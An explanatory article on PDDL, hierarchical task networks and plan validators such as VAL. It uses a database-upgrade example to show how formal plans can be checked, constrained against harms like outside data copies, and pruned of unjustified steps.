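# PDDL and hierarchical task networks as plan formats that can be audited

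## What does a formal plan write down that an ordinary plan leaves out?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. The most widely used formal language for describing these problems is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A PDDL description lists the available actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. Researchers first needed such descriptions because a general search program cannot find a plan without them. The descriptions also let anyone who has them check a plan before execution, without knowing or trusting whatever produced it. Hierarchical task networks, a related family of formats, also specify the permitted ways of breaking a large task into smaller ones.

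### Plans in prose

Most plans that people review are prose. Coding agents, which are language models that use tools to read and edit software, now often write one before they start work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a "plan mode" for this, and the blog post *what is plan mode* (2025) reports that it produces a markdown file with no structure beyond its text. Anthropic's course page for engineers, *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, has the engineer correct that file before Claude writes any code. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a similar routine for Google's agent, which studies the codebase in a read-only mode and then proposes a strategy for the user to review.

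Reviewing an ordinary plan is useful because a reader may notice a wrong file or a missing test, but the plan can leave out what each step requires. For example, a plan for upgrading a database might read: "Stop the database, back it up, upgrade it, start it again." An experienced administrator will fill in requirements the plan omits, such as keeping the database offline during the upgrade and having a backup before it begins. A less experienced one may fill in different requirements. A program can't check any of them because the plan lists only the four actions. *Soteria* (2026), a paper on verified planning for language-model agents, raises the same objection to two earlier agent designs, Plan-and-Solve and Plan-and-Act, which separate planning from execution but produce plans without formal semantics.

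Some evidence suggests that unstated requirements lead to failures. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave agents tasks in ordinary language, while a PDDL model hidden from them defined what each action required and changed. Most failed episodes ended because an agent attempted an action whose requirements were not met, and the agents changed their surroundings far more often than they inspected them. Human reviewers might do better than these agents, but a reviewer who has only a prose plan also lacks a list of requirements to check the steps against.

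### States and actions

The usual way of writing down such requirements comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program that planned how a robot would move among objects and push them. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described the design in a technical note, *STRIPS*, before the program was finished, and Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented it in a conference paper, also cited here as *STRIPS*. In the 1970 note, a set of logical formulas describes the world at one moment. Each action, or "operator", has a name, a precondition and two lists of effects, one of formulas to add to the description and one of formulas to delete from it.

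Later researchers kept the name STRIPS for a simpler version in which plain facts replace the formulas. In this version a *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment. An *action* a has three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(a), the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). The action applies in a state s only if every one of its preconditions is in s. If it applies, the next state is

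next(s, a) = (s minus del(a)) plus add(a)

and if it does not apply, there is no next state. Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019), in *HDDL*, give the same rule in set notation. The order of the two operations matters in one odd case: a fact that appears in both lists ends up true, because the addition comes last.

A *goal* is a set of facts that must hold at the end. A sequence of actions is a *plan* for that goal if the first action applies in the initial state, each later action applies in the state produced by the action before it, and the final state contains every fact in the goal. A *classical planner* is a program that searches for a plan, assuming that the initial state is fully known and that every action has exactly its listed effects.

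Planning of this kind changes only a description of the world. Nilsson and Fikes separated the operator, which transforms that description, from the routine that makes the robot move. A step goes wrong in execution when the routine doesn't produce the change the operator describes.

### The database example

The upgrade moves a database from an old version of its software to a new one. In formal terms, the initial state is {running, old-version} and the goal is {running, new-version}. Five actions are available, each with a cost of 1, so a plan's cost equals its number of steps.

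| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | running | stopped | running |
| back-up | stopped | backed-up | – |
| copy-out | backed-up | copied-out | – |
| upgrade | stopped, backed-up, old-version | new-version | old-version |
| start | stopped | running | stopped |

Only stop applies in the initial state. Its single precondition, running, is met, and the rule removes running and adds stopped, which leaves {old-version, stopped}. A planner could then apply back-up, or return to the initial state with start. The rule gives no next state for upgrade, because backed-up is absent. The table thus records that a backup must come first, which the administrator knew but left unstated.

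A four-step plan (stop, back-up, upgrade, start) reaches the goal, and so does a five-step plan (stop, back-up, copy-out, upgrade, start). Their final states differ by one fact, copied-out.

Copy-out sends the backup to an outside host, and it is the step a reviewer should worry about. It might be a sensible precaution against fire in the server room, or it might be the theft of every record in the database. Nothing in the table distinguishes the two, and a classical planner would treat the name copied-out no differently from x7. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used this fact in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* when they replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects in a set of planning problems with random strings, which does not affect classical planners. People do read names, and a badly chosen one can mislead them. If the action were called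 "archive", fewer reviewers would question it. But in the formal version, they can always look in the row for copy-out to find every effect it has in the model.

### The two files of PDDL

PDDL appeared in 1998 as the notation for a planning competition at AIPS-98, a conference on planning systems. A committee led by Drew McDermott of Yale University wrote the manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), hoping that researchers would share problems and compare their planners on them. Because the planners being compared search in different ways, the committee left out all advice on how to search and described only what it called the "physics" of a domain: which facts there are, which actions are possible and what they do. This helps a reviewer because the meaning of a plan does not depend on the program that found it. Fox and Long, who extended the language for the 2002 competition,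 caution in *PDDL2.1* that any model of a physical system simplifies it, so no model is pure physics.

In PDDL the upgrade action looks like this:

```
(:action upgrade
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (stopped) (backed-up) (old-version))
  :effect (and (new-version) (not (old-version))))
```

PDDL writes deletions among the effects, as in `(not (old-version))`, instead of in a separate delete list. The parameter list is empty because the example has only one database. If the company had fifty, the author would write `?d - database` in the parameter list and replace `(stopped)` with `(stopped ?d)`. The planner would then substitute each database for the variable `?d`, so one written action would cover all fifty.

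The five actions, together with a declaration of the facts they mention, make up the *action model*, which PDDL users call the domain file. The *problem file* holds what is particular to one task:

```
(define (problem upgrade-to-new)
  (:domain database)
  (:init (running) (old-version))
  (:goal (and (running) (new-version))))
```

Fox and Long describe the separation of domain from problem as an early design decision that lets an author pair one domain with many problems. It can also divide the work of reviewing. A database team can check the action model once, carefully, with the people who know what the upgrade script does, and each new task then adds only a few lines to read. However, a mistake in the action model affects every later task that uses it. If the author forgets to make start remove the fact stopped, every plan ending in start will leave the database listed as both running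 and stopped. PDDL's syntax doesn't mark these two facts as opposites, so only the effects of stop and start can prevent both from being true at once.

PDDL still uses two files. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify what language-model agents do, describes it this way and calls it the standard input language for planners. Later versions of PDDL added features such as numbers and durations, but its core is still the STRIPS rule.

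### What omission means

Both files leave out most of what is true about a database, even most of what the example's vocabulary could express. Two conventions determine how to interpret these omissions, and a reviewer who does not know them will misread the files.

The first is the *closed-world assumption*. Under the 1998 manual, any fact that the problem file does not list as initially true counts as false, unless the author declares an open world. Fox and Long therefore describe the initial state as an exhaustive list. In the example, stopped, backed-up, new-version and copied-out all start as false because the problem file doesn't list them.

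Suppose an administrator made a backup last night but nobody entered it in the problem file. The planner will treat the backup as nonexistent and include a new one in the plan, which is wasteful but harmless. An omission can do more damage when a precondition requires a fact to be false, which PDDL also permits. A careful author might let `stop` apply only if `(not (clients-connected))` holds. If clients are connected but the problem file omits that fact, the precondition counts as satisfied and the plan will cut the clients off, even though the safeguard in the action model is written correctly.

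Under the second convention, an action changes only the facts mentioned in its effects. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this rule in response to what logicians call the frame problem. In an earlier problem solver, which Cordell Green had built on a theorem prover, the author had to state which relations each action left alone. For example, Green's system needed an axiom that boxes stay where they are when a robot moves to another place. The database example has five actions and six facts, which make thirty action-fact pairs, and the table records a change for eight of them. Without the convention, the table's author would have to write a statement for each of the other twenty-two.

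The convention keeps action models short enough to read, but it works only if the author remembers every effect that matters. By the rules above, the sequence stop, back-up, start, stop, upgrade, start is a valid plan. But the database runs between the backup and the upgrade, and users may write new records that the backup will not contain. The fact backed-up stays true after the restart because start does not list it as an effect. In this model, backed-up therefore means only that a backup was made at some point, however long ago, which is not what a reader would expect from the English word "backup". To exclude such plans, the author has to add backed-up to the facts that start makes false.

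### Tasks in place of goals

A *hierarchical task network* (HTN) problem starts from a task to carry out, whereas a PDDL problem starts from facts to bring about. Höller and colleagues distinguish primitive tasks, which are the actions already described, from compound tasks, which have no preconditions or effects of their own. A *method* gives one way of replacing a compound task with smaller tasks, which may be fully or partially ordered. The planner applies methods until only actions remain, and the result is a solution if those actions can run from the initial state in an order that the network permits. The problem may also specify facts that must hold at the end, but this is optional. In the database example, a compound task called renew might have a single method consisting of stop, back-up, upgrade and start. An organisation can write its approved procedures as methods in the same way.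 The 1998 version of PDDL already had a syntax for hierarchical actions. However, according to Fox and Long, hierarchical planners differed too deeply for a common standard to succeed, and *PDDL papers*, a list kept by ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, notes that the version for the 2000 competition omitted hierarchical actions. Höller and colleagues proposed HDDL as a new common format in 2019. *HDDLGym* (2025), a paper on a software tool for HDDL problems, describes HDDL as adding two constructs to PDDL, the task and the method.

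### What "auditable" means

A plan is *auditable* with respect to a specific question if a program or a person can answer that question from the written model. For example, an auditor can check whether the database stops before the upgrade begins, because the action model and the plan together determine the answer. The auditor can't check whether the plan is safe, because neither of the two files defines safety.

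The safety constraints in the 1998 PDDL manual show how exact an audit question has to be. Authors could attach these constraints to a domain, and the manual's example is a rule that a software agent must not delete files without a copy on tape. Under the manual's definition, a plan may break the constraint along the way as long as it holds again at the end, and the agent need not repair violations that existed before the plan began. An auditor who reports that a plan satisfies the constraint has therefore not shown that it holds at every moment, as most readers would assume. The 2000 competition version also dropped safety constraints, and the language only later regained rules about the whole course of a plan.

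With a written model, a program called a validator can check whether every step of a database plan applies when its turn comes and whether the last state contains the goal. Additional tools are needed to check whether the plan keeps to the stated rules, whether each step has a reason, and whether all the steps come from approved procedures. They are also needed to check a planner's claim that no plan exists, or that none is cheaper than the one it offers. No one can determine from the two files alone whether they match the actual database and the request that somebody made.

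## How does a validator check a plan, and what does its approval prove?

A validator checks a plan by simulating it. It starts from the initial state in the problem file and uses the action model to compute the state after each action. It doesn't search for a plan of its own, and the check is the same whether a planner, a person or a language model wrote the plan.

### The upgrade, step by step

For the four-step plan, a validator computes these states:

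| Step | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (initial state) | – | running, old-version |
| 1. stop | running | stopped, old-version |
| 2. back-up | stopped | stopped, old-version, backed-up |
| 3. upgrade | stopped, backed-up, old-version | stopped, backed-up, new-version |
| 4. start | stopped | running, backed-up, new-version |

Each precondition in the middle column appears in the state one row above it. The last state contains running and new-version, so the plan is valid. It also contains backed-up, which doesn't matter because a goal lists only the facts that must hold.

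Suppose an administrator leaves out the backup and submits the plan stop, upgrade, start. After stop, the state is {stopped, old-version}. Upgrade requires three facts, but only these two hold, so the plan fails at its second step. A plan can also fail at the end. In the plan stop, back-up, start, every action can be applied in turn, but the final state contains old-version instead of new-version.

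How much a rejection tells the administrator depends on the validator and its settings. The best-known validator for PDDL is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). By default, it reports only that the plan failed. A more detailed mode also identifies the failed action and advises how the state would have to change. For the missing backup, the advice would be to set `(backed-up)` to true.

VAL works out this advice from the structure of the precondition. If several conditions are joined by "and", it lists every one that fails, and the user must fix them all. If they are joined by "or", fixing one is enough. The program's download page, King's College London's *VAL*, gives the example of a book-reading action whose precondition holds if the reader has the book and it is open, or if the book is not worth reading. When the book is closed, VAL advises the user to make either `book-open` true or `book-is-worth-reading`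 false. Both changes satisfy the precondition, but only the first would help someone who wants to read the book.

Someone could make the same kind of bad repair in the database example by adding backed-up to the initial state in the problem file. The three-step plan would then pass although nobody had made a backup. When a rejected plan later passes, a reviewer should therefore check whether the author changed the plan or the files.

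### The cost of checking

A validator reads a classical plan once from beginning to end. At each step it looks up a few preconditions and adds or removes a few facts. If no action mentions more than k facts, a plan of n steps needs at most k × n of these operations, plus a look-up for each fact in the goal. A plan twice as long therefore takes about twice as long to check. The four-step plan needs fifteen operations: six precondition look-ups, seven changes of fact and two goal look-ups.

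Finding a plan can take far more work than checking one. Five actions can form 625 different sequences of four steps and almost ten million sequences of ten. Good planners avoid trying most of them, but their search can still grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

The single pass is enough only for questions about the plan itself. A validator can add up the plan's cost, which is 4 here, but determining whether a lower-cost plan exists requires a different kind of proof. Checking whether a plan follows an HTN's approved methods can also be harder, because the validator may have to work out which methods would produce the plan.

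### How VAL handles time and quantities

VAL was written for the 2002 International Planning Competition. *Validating plans with continuous effects* (Howey and Long, 2003) reports that entrants produced over 5,000 plans, far too many to judge by hand. Drew McDermott had already written a simple validator, but it accepted only plans whose actions happen one after another, and the 2002 competition introduced actions that take time and can overlap.

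The competitors also used VAL to debug their own planners. Howey and colleagues observe that few people read a formal language definition in detail, and even fewer understand all of it. A validator lets people try small plans to see whether the language works as they thought. It also helps designers who have proved their planners sound, since such a proof relies on their own reading of PDDL.

An action with a duration can have preconditions at its start and at its end, as well as an *invariant*, a condition that must hold the whole time in between. Suppose the backup takes thirty minutes and the database must stay stopped throughout. A plan might restart the database after twenty minutes, when the start action's precondition is true. VAL would reject this plan because it checks the invariant after every action within the thirty minutes, and the invariant becomes false at minute twenty. When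 two actions happen at the same instant, VAL also requires that neither interferes with the other, for example by removing a fact the other needs.

Quantities that change continuously require more mathematics. Howey and Long describe a generator that must run for 100 time units. It burns one unit of fuel per time unit and can hold 60 units, so it has to be refuelled along the way from two spare tanks of 25 units each. The fuel flows out of a tank quickly at first and then more slowly. If an operator opens the first tank five time units after the generator starts, the generator then contains 55 units, and t time units later it contains

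V(t) = −0.04t² + t + 55

The tank takes 25 time units to empty. The formula gives 55 at both t = 0 and t = 25, which is below the limit of 60, but it gives more than 60 from about t = 6.9 to t = 18.1, so the generator overflows. A validator that checked only the moments when actions begin or end would miss this. VAL finds the times at which the level crosses 60 and rejects the plan. The operator has to wait until 6.25 time units after the start, when the generator contains 53.75 units and the level will peak at exactly 60.

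Some formulas are harder to solve. *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, a short note from the same year (Howey and Long, 2003), guaranteed a verdict only if all continuous effects were linear, or if they were polynomial and no invariant involved a polynomial above the second degree. By 2004 VAL covered polynomials more generally and some exponential functions.

Users can also tell VAL to assume that an invariant holds when it is too complex to check. King's College London warns that a plan approved this way is valid only if the assumption is true. Another setting, 0.01 time units by default, determines how close together two actions must be for VAL to treat them as simultaneous. Two reviewers with the same files but different settings can therefore get different verdicts, so a record of an approval should include the validator's version and options.

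In *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) extended VAL to cover events, which are changes that are not actions in the plan, such as a bath overflowing while the tap runs. An event happens when its condition becomes true, so VAL has to look for such moments between the plan's steps. This can add a lot of work. In one of the paper's examples, a gas explosion could involve any of 5 kitchens and any of 362 matches, which gives 1,810 possible events to check at each point in the plan. If an event's condition already holds in the initial state, the event can't happen until the condition has become false and then true again, so a plan that begins with a lit match in a kitchen full of gas would involve no explosion.

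### Plans for a Mars lander

*Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) describes a project in which the same group used VAL. The European Space Agency funded the project, and the test case was Beagle 2, a small lander that failed on arrival at Mars in December 2003. In *mixed-initiative planning*, people and software build a plan together. Howey and colleagues recommended this approach for tasks whose goals no planning language can express, perhaps because the goals are political, ambiguous or secret. A person can keep such goals in mind while writing the plan, and the validator checks that the plan can be carried out.

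Beagle 2's operations team already had a partial description of the lander's activities, and a simple program could translate it into PDDL. The description began with just over 50 actions and grew to nearly 70. In the paper's example, an operator wants to examine a rock named "peanuts". In the first draft of the plan, the lander moves its arm close to the rock, takes a picture with a stereo camera and then takes a series of microscope images.

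VAL rejected the draft plan because the microscope was out of focus and the arm was not at the rock. Only one action could focus the microscope, so the repair software added it, along with another arm movement. A later version of the plan scheduled that movement during the stereo picture, when the arm had to stay still. The software then moved the picture 99 seconds earlier and delayed the next three actions by 66 seconds, and VAL accepted the result. The designers made the software stop after each round of repairs so that the operator could accept, change or refuse them.

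The accepted plan failed a second test that began with a nearly empty battery. The instruments would draw power early in the morning, before the solar panels had recharged the battery, and the charge would fall below its minimum. The remedy was to do everything later in the day, but the repair software couldn't yet make that change on its own. Only the initial state had changed between the two tests. An approval therefore applies to one plan from one initial state, and a reviewer needs to validate the plan again if the situation changes before execution.

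### Errors in the validators themselves

A validator is also software and can contain mistakes. VAL is written in C++ with many optimisations for speed, which make its code hard to compare with the definition of PDDL. Patrik Haslum wrote another validator, *INVAL*, in Common Lisp, aiming to follow the definition more closely. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports faults in both.

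The most serious fault made VAL approve invalid plans, because it could confuse two facts if their names spelled the same thing when run together. For example, it treated `(P O AOB)` as satisfying the precondition `(P OA OB)`. In a company with many databases, a backup of database `a` on host `bc` might then count as a backup of database `ab` on host `c`. VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans that included an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 of the competition problems tested. INVAL ran forever on some models whose types referred to each other in a circle.

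Abdulaziz and Lammich found the false approvals using their own examples, and none occurred on the competition problems. They take this as an argument for proof over testing. They reported all the faults to the developers.

Abdulaziz and Lammich instead wrote a validator and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing definitions and proofs whose small core checks every inference. They first defined in logic what a valid plan is. They then wrote an efficient checking procedure and proved that it accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well-formed and the plan meets the definition. Isabelle generated the running code from that procedure.

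To rely on the proof, a reader must still agree with the definition, so it helps that the definition is short. The rule for applying an action takes 3 lines in Isabelle, compared with 23 in INVAL and 75 in VAL, although the authors call these counts only indicative because the programs support different features. The verified validator is still reasonably fast. On the problems where INVAL took longest, its slowest run lasted about 39 times as long as the verified validator's. VAL was faster than both.

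The proof does not cover the parser that reads the PDDL files or the code that displays the verdict. If the parser misread a precondition, the verified procedure would check the plan against the wrong precondition.

Writing the definition also exposed places where PDDL is unclear. A PDDL author can declare that an object has "either" of two types. Suppose a database is declared as either a primary or a replica, and an action accepts only primaries. Abdulaziz and Lammich decided that the action can't use that database, because every type the object might have must be one that the action accepts. PDDL's grammar also permits "either" in the declaration of a type, but they left that feature out because they found that validators interpreted it differently. When the language is ambiguous, two validators can produce different results for the same plan even if neither has a bug.

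Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, extended the method to actions with durations. Fox and Long's original definition of a valid timed plan was long and hard to read because it was close to a checking procedure. Abdulaziz and Koller wrote a shorter definition and proved that it agrees with a version close to the original. Their validator uses exact fractions for time, so it needs no tolerance setting. VAL does need one, and can reject a valid plan if the user sets it too high. The new validator gave the same verdict as VAL on every problem tested from the 2014 competition. It was slower, but never took more than a second. This agreement is some reassurance about VAL on ordinary problems, but the earlier faults had not shown up on ordinary problems either.

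Both verified validators support only part of PDDL, and neither lists support for rules about the whole course of a plan. For those rules, a reviewer has to rely on VAL or another unverified program.

### Rules about the whole plan

The database example needs such a rule because the five-step plan passes every check so far. After copy-out, its third step, the state is {stopped, old-version, backed-up, copied-out}. Upgrade and start then apply as before, and the plan ends in {running, new-version, backed-up, copied-out}, which contains the goal. The validator accepts the plan even though it sends the backup to an outside host, because neither file contains a rule against doing so.

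PDDL's third version, which Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, designed for the fifth planning competition, lets an author forbid it. The new rules are called *trajectory constraints* because they apply to the whole sequence of states. Three of them are particularly useful for audits:

| Constraint | When a plan satisfies it |
|---|---|
| `(always p)` | p is true in every state, including the first and the last |
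| `(sometime-before p q)` | if p is true in some state, q was true in an earlier one |
| `(at-most-once p)` | p is true during no more than one unbroken run of states |

For the database, an author could write:

```
(:constraints (and
  (always (not (copied-out)))
  (sometime-before (new-version) (backed-up))
  (at-most-once (stopped))))
```

The first constraint forbids the outside copy. The second requires a backup before the new version is in place. Its two facts are easy to put in the wrong order, because the one that must come first is written last. The third permits only one outage, so the database may remain stopped for several steps but may not stop again after a restart.

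The table below applies these constraints to three plans. The last, from the previous section, restarts the database between the backup and the upgrade: stop, back-up, start, stop, upgrade, start.

| Plan | Without constraints | always | sometime-before | at-most-once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Five-step | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| With restart | passes | passes | passes | fails |

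Once the author adds `(always (not (copied-out)))`, the five-step plan fails at the state after copy-out. The plan with a restart breaks the one-outage limit but satisfies the backup rule, even though its backup may be out of date, because that rule requires only that `backed-up` was true at some earlier point.

The `always` in the rule catches violations that a plan later undoes. Suppose another action deleted the outside copy and made copied-out false. A plan could then send the backup out, complete the upgrade and delete the copy. A rule about the final state alone would permit this, just as the safety constraints of 1998 permitted violations along the way. Under `always`, the plan still fails, because copied-out was true for part of it.

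These checks fit into the validator's single pass. For `always`, it tests each state in turn. For `sometime-before`, it only has to record whether the earlier fact has been true yet, and for `at-most-once`, whether an unbroken run of states where the fact is true has already ended. According to King's College London, VAL has covered trajectory constraints since at least its May 2006 version.

A constraint can detect only what the action model records. If another action emailed a report with the backup attached, but the action's author didn't list copied-out among its effects, a plan with that action would satisfy all three constraints.

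### Preferences

The constraints so far are hard, so a plan that breaks one is invalid. PDDL3 also has soft constraints, called *preferences*. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) introduced them as a way to describe the quality of a plan. A plan that breaks a preference is still valid, but it may score worse. The person who writes the planning problem sets how much worse by giving each violation a weight. In a delivery lorry example from Planning.wiki, an online guide to PDDL, failing to visit London before Glasgow has a weight of 10 and failing to end at the depot has a weight of 5.

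An author could make the rule against outside copies a preference with a weight of 10, added to the cost of the actions. The four-step plan would still cost 4, and the five-step plan would cost 15. A planner minimizing total cost would choose the four-step plan, but a validator would accept both. If avoiding the copy added more than 10 to the cost of the actions, the lowest-cost plan would send the data out.

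A preference might suit a rule about which server to use first, but it would be a strange way to treat the theft of customer records. Preferences and hard constraints look almost the same in the file, since both can contain exactly the same `always` formula. A reviewer should check which kind each important rule is before relying on the word "valid".

### Training a planner on the validator's verdicts

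Trajectory constraints can also help to train a planner. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to write robot plans, using PDDL3 constraints as the safety rules. The models had to be small enough to run on a robot's own computer.

Xu and colleagues first built problems in which the safety rule made a difference. They took a problem with a valid plan and added a constraint that the plan broke. They kept the new problem only if a planner could find another plan that obeyed the constraint. The five-step and four-step database plans would form such a pair, with the ban on outside copies as the added constraint. The tasks came from four standard planning domains, which involve stacking blocks, transporting things by ferry, moving objects with grippers and using a spanner.

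Training had two stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate plans that had passed validation. In the second, they proposed four plans for each prompt, and each plan's reward depended on the validator's verdict. A plan scored −1 if it was unreadable, −0.9 to −0.7 if it had an unmet precondition, −0.6 to −0.4 if it broke a safety rule, −0.3 to −0.1 if it was safe but missed the goal, and 1 if it succeeded. Within each range, plans that came closer to the goal scored higher.

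The table gives the share of 200 test problems for which each model wrote a fully valid plan:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-8B | 0% | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 67.0% | 76.0% |

Two much larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded on 26.5% and 31.0% of the problems without special training. But none of the models was allowed to write out reasoning before answering, so these figures probably understate what the larger ones can do.

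Safety rule violations look rare in these results, at 1% or less for every model, partly because the validator checked the safety rules only on plans whose actions could all be carried out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 73% of plans failed before reaching that check.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that the training improved safety. Xu and colleagues trained one version of the smallest model on plans for problems without safety constraints. That version reached the goal in 17.5% of the tests, and 80% of those plans broke a safety rule. Another version, trained by imitation on the problems where the rule made a difference, reached the goal in 59.5% of the tests, and 0.8% of those plans broke a rule.

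Training changed how often the models wrote acceptable plans, but each plan still needed checking. When Xu and colleagues tried the system on a real robot arm that stacked blocks, they let it carry out only validated plans. Two versions of the smallest model had 30 trials each. The validator accepted 36 of the 60 plans, and the arm completed 27. The other nine failed because the arm placed a block too imprecisely or the stack grew beyond its reach. Those plans were valid, but the action model did not represent the arm's precision or reach.

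### What approval proves

A validator's approval proves that a plan will work if the problem file describes the initial state correctly, every action has exactly the effects in the action model, and nothing else changes the facts while the plan runs. Under those conditions, every step will be possible when its turn comes, the plan will obey every hard constraint, and the goal will hold at the end. The proof also depends on the validator working correctly, which Abdulaziz and Lammich made more certain.

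Each of these conditions can fail in the database upgrade. The backup command may finish without an error but leave a damaged file, so backed-up is true in the model but the company has no usable backup. A colleague who doesn't know about the upgrade may restart the database halfway through. The validator hasn't made a mistake in either case, because the plan works in the situation the files describe.

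Approval also doesn't cover harms that nobody wrote down. The constraint on copied-out covers one such harm but not others. If the upgrade script also deleted the record of who had accessed the database, the plan would still pass, because none of the six facts in the model concerns that record. To judge whether a plan is safe, a reviewer must therefore check which harms the model can represent and whether a hard constraint forbids them.

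A rejection also depends on the model. If the problem file omits last night's backup, the validator will reject a plan that relies on it, even if the plan would have worked.

People can find some of these mistakes by running the validator on plans whose outcome they already know. If it accepts a plan known to fail in practice, the model leaves something out. If it rejects a plan known to work, the model is too strict or contains an error. For the database, the plan with a restart is such a test. With the constraints removed, the validator accepts it, which shows that start should remove backed-up but doesn't. Once the author adds that effect, the plan fails at its fifth step, upgrade, and the four-step plan still passes.

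## Can a reviewer tell whether every step has a reason?

If no constraint forbids outside copies, a validator accepts both database plans, even though copy-out contributes nothing to the upgrade. To learn what each step is for, a reviewer has to trace which steps supply the facts that other steps need.

### Causal links

A *causal link* records one such supply as a producer, a fact and a consumer. In the four-step plan, (back-up, backed-up, upgrade) is a causal link, because back-up makes backed-up true and upgrade needs it. The initial state can also be a producer, and the goal can be a consumer.

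A step is a *threat* to a link if it could come between the producer and the consumer and delete the fact. For example, `start` deletes `stopped`, so it threatens the link (`stop`, `stopped`, `upgrade`). *Tight Bounds for Hybrid Planning* (Bercher, Lin and Alford, 2022) explains that the threatening step must come either before the producer or after the consumer. `start` can't come before `stop`, because it needs `stopped` and only `stop` supplies that fact, so it must come after `upgrade`. A reviewer can therefore use links to explain a step's position as well as its presence.

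*Rationale in Planning* (Polyak and Tate, 1998) traces the idea to the 1970s. Gerald Sussman's program HACKER repaired faulty plans by finding where one step had undone something that another step relied on. Austin Tate's planner Nonlin then recorded a "goal structure" as it planned, which listed each condition, the step where it had to hold, and the steps that could supply it. In a building plan, an entry might record that one step needs the scaffolding to be up and that an earlier step puts it up.

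SNLP, a planner based on a 1991 algorithm by David McAllester and David Rosenblitt, recorded each link as the triple used here. UCPOP, which Scott Penberthy and Daniel Weld published in 1992, extended the approach to a richer language for actions. Both were *partial-order planners*, which leave two steps unordered until there is a reason to put one first. Such a planner picks a precondition that no step supplies yet, chooses or adds a step to supply it, records the link and orders the steps to remove any threats. It stops when every precondition has a link and no threats remain. Any order of steps that satisfies the recorded constraints will then work.

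A planner of this kind adds a step only to supply a fact, so it would never have added copy-out to the upgrade. Most current classical planners search through states instead and output only a list of actions. A reviewer can still recover the links from that list with a program that traces each precondition back to the last step that made it true, or to the initial state if no step did.

The five-step plan has nine links:

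| Producer | Fact | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| initial state | running | stop |
| initial state | old-version | upgrade |
| stop | stopped | back-up, upgrade, start |
| back-up | backed-up | copy-out, upgrade |
| copy-out | copied-out | none |
| upgrade | new-version | goal |
| start | running | goal |

The `copy-out` step consumes a fact but supplies nothing that a later step or the goal uses. Every other step has a chain of links to the goal. For example, `stop` supplies the fact `stopped` to `upgrade`, which supplies `new-version` to the goal.

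Causal links can also connect larger tasks. In *hybrid planning*, which combines these links with hierarchical task networks, a compound task may have its own preconditions and effects. For example, the task renew could produce new-version for the goal. When the planner replaces renew with smaller tasks, the method specifies which of them takes over the link, in this case upgrade. Bercher and colleagues put this information in the method so that each replacement has only one possible result.

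### Grades of justification

A chain of links to the goal is a fairly weak reason for a step. Suppose the problem file lists last night's backup, so backed-up is true from the start. In the four-step plan, back-up still has a link to upgrade because it is the last step to make backed-up true, but the plan would work without it.

Eugene Fink and Qiang Yang separated several grades of justification in 1992. Fink and Yang (1993), in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, set them out from weakest to strongest. Three of them matter most for an audit:

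| Grade | When a plan has it | Cost of checking a plan of n steps |
|---|---|---|
| Backward justified | every step has a chain of links to the goal | polynomial: trace the links back from the goal |
| Well-justified | removing any single step makes the plan invalid | polynomial: run the validator n times, leaving out a different step each time |
| Perfectly justified | removing any group of steps makes the plan invalid | NP-complete: there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups to consider |

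"NP-complete" means no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. A five-step plan has 31 possible groups of steps, while a fifty-step plan has more than 10¹⁵.

The last two grades differ because a group of steps can support one another without contributing anything as a group. Consider a plan that restarts the database once before the backup:

stop, start, stop, back-up, upgrade, start

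No single step can be removed. Without the first stop, the first start fails because the database is already running. Without the first start, the second stop fails because the database is already stopped. Without the second stop, back-up fails because the database is still running. The last three steps are necessary for the same reasons as in the four-step plan. The plan is therefore well-justified, and every step also has a chain of links to the goal.

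Yet a reviewer can remove the first start and the second stop together, which leaves the four-step plan. The first start serves only to make running true for the second stop, which is necessary only because that start came before it. A reviewer who questioned one step at a time would find a good reason for each. Fink and Yang's own example is a plan to fill a cup with water, empty it, fill it again and put it in a microwave.

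### Removing unnecessary steps

Fink and Yang also described a faster procedure that finds many such groups. Nakhost and Müller (2010), in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search*, later presented it as Action Elimination. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) describes the later version as a reinvention. It works as follows:

1. Choose the first step of the plan as the candidate for removal.
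2. Simulate the plan without the candidate, and skip every later step whose preconditions no longer hold.
3. If the final state contains the goal, delete the candidate and all the skipped steps. Otherwise, put them back.
4. Repeat with the next remaining step until every step has been the candidate or has gone.

On the six-step plan above, the procedure first tries removing the first stop. The first start then no longer applies, so the simulation skips it. The second stop and the last three steps still work and reach the goal, so the procedure deletes the first two steps. On the five-step plan, it deletes only copy-out. The running time grows at most in proportion to n² × p, where p is the largest number of preconditions of any step.

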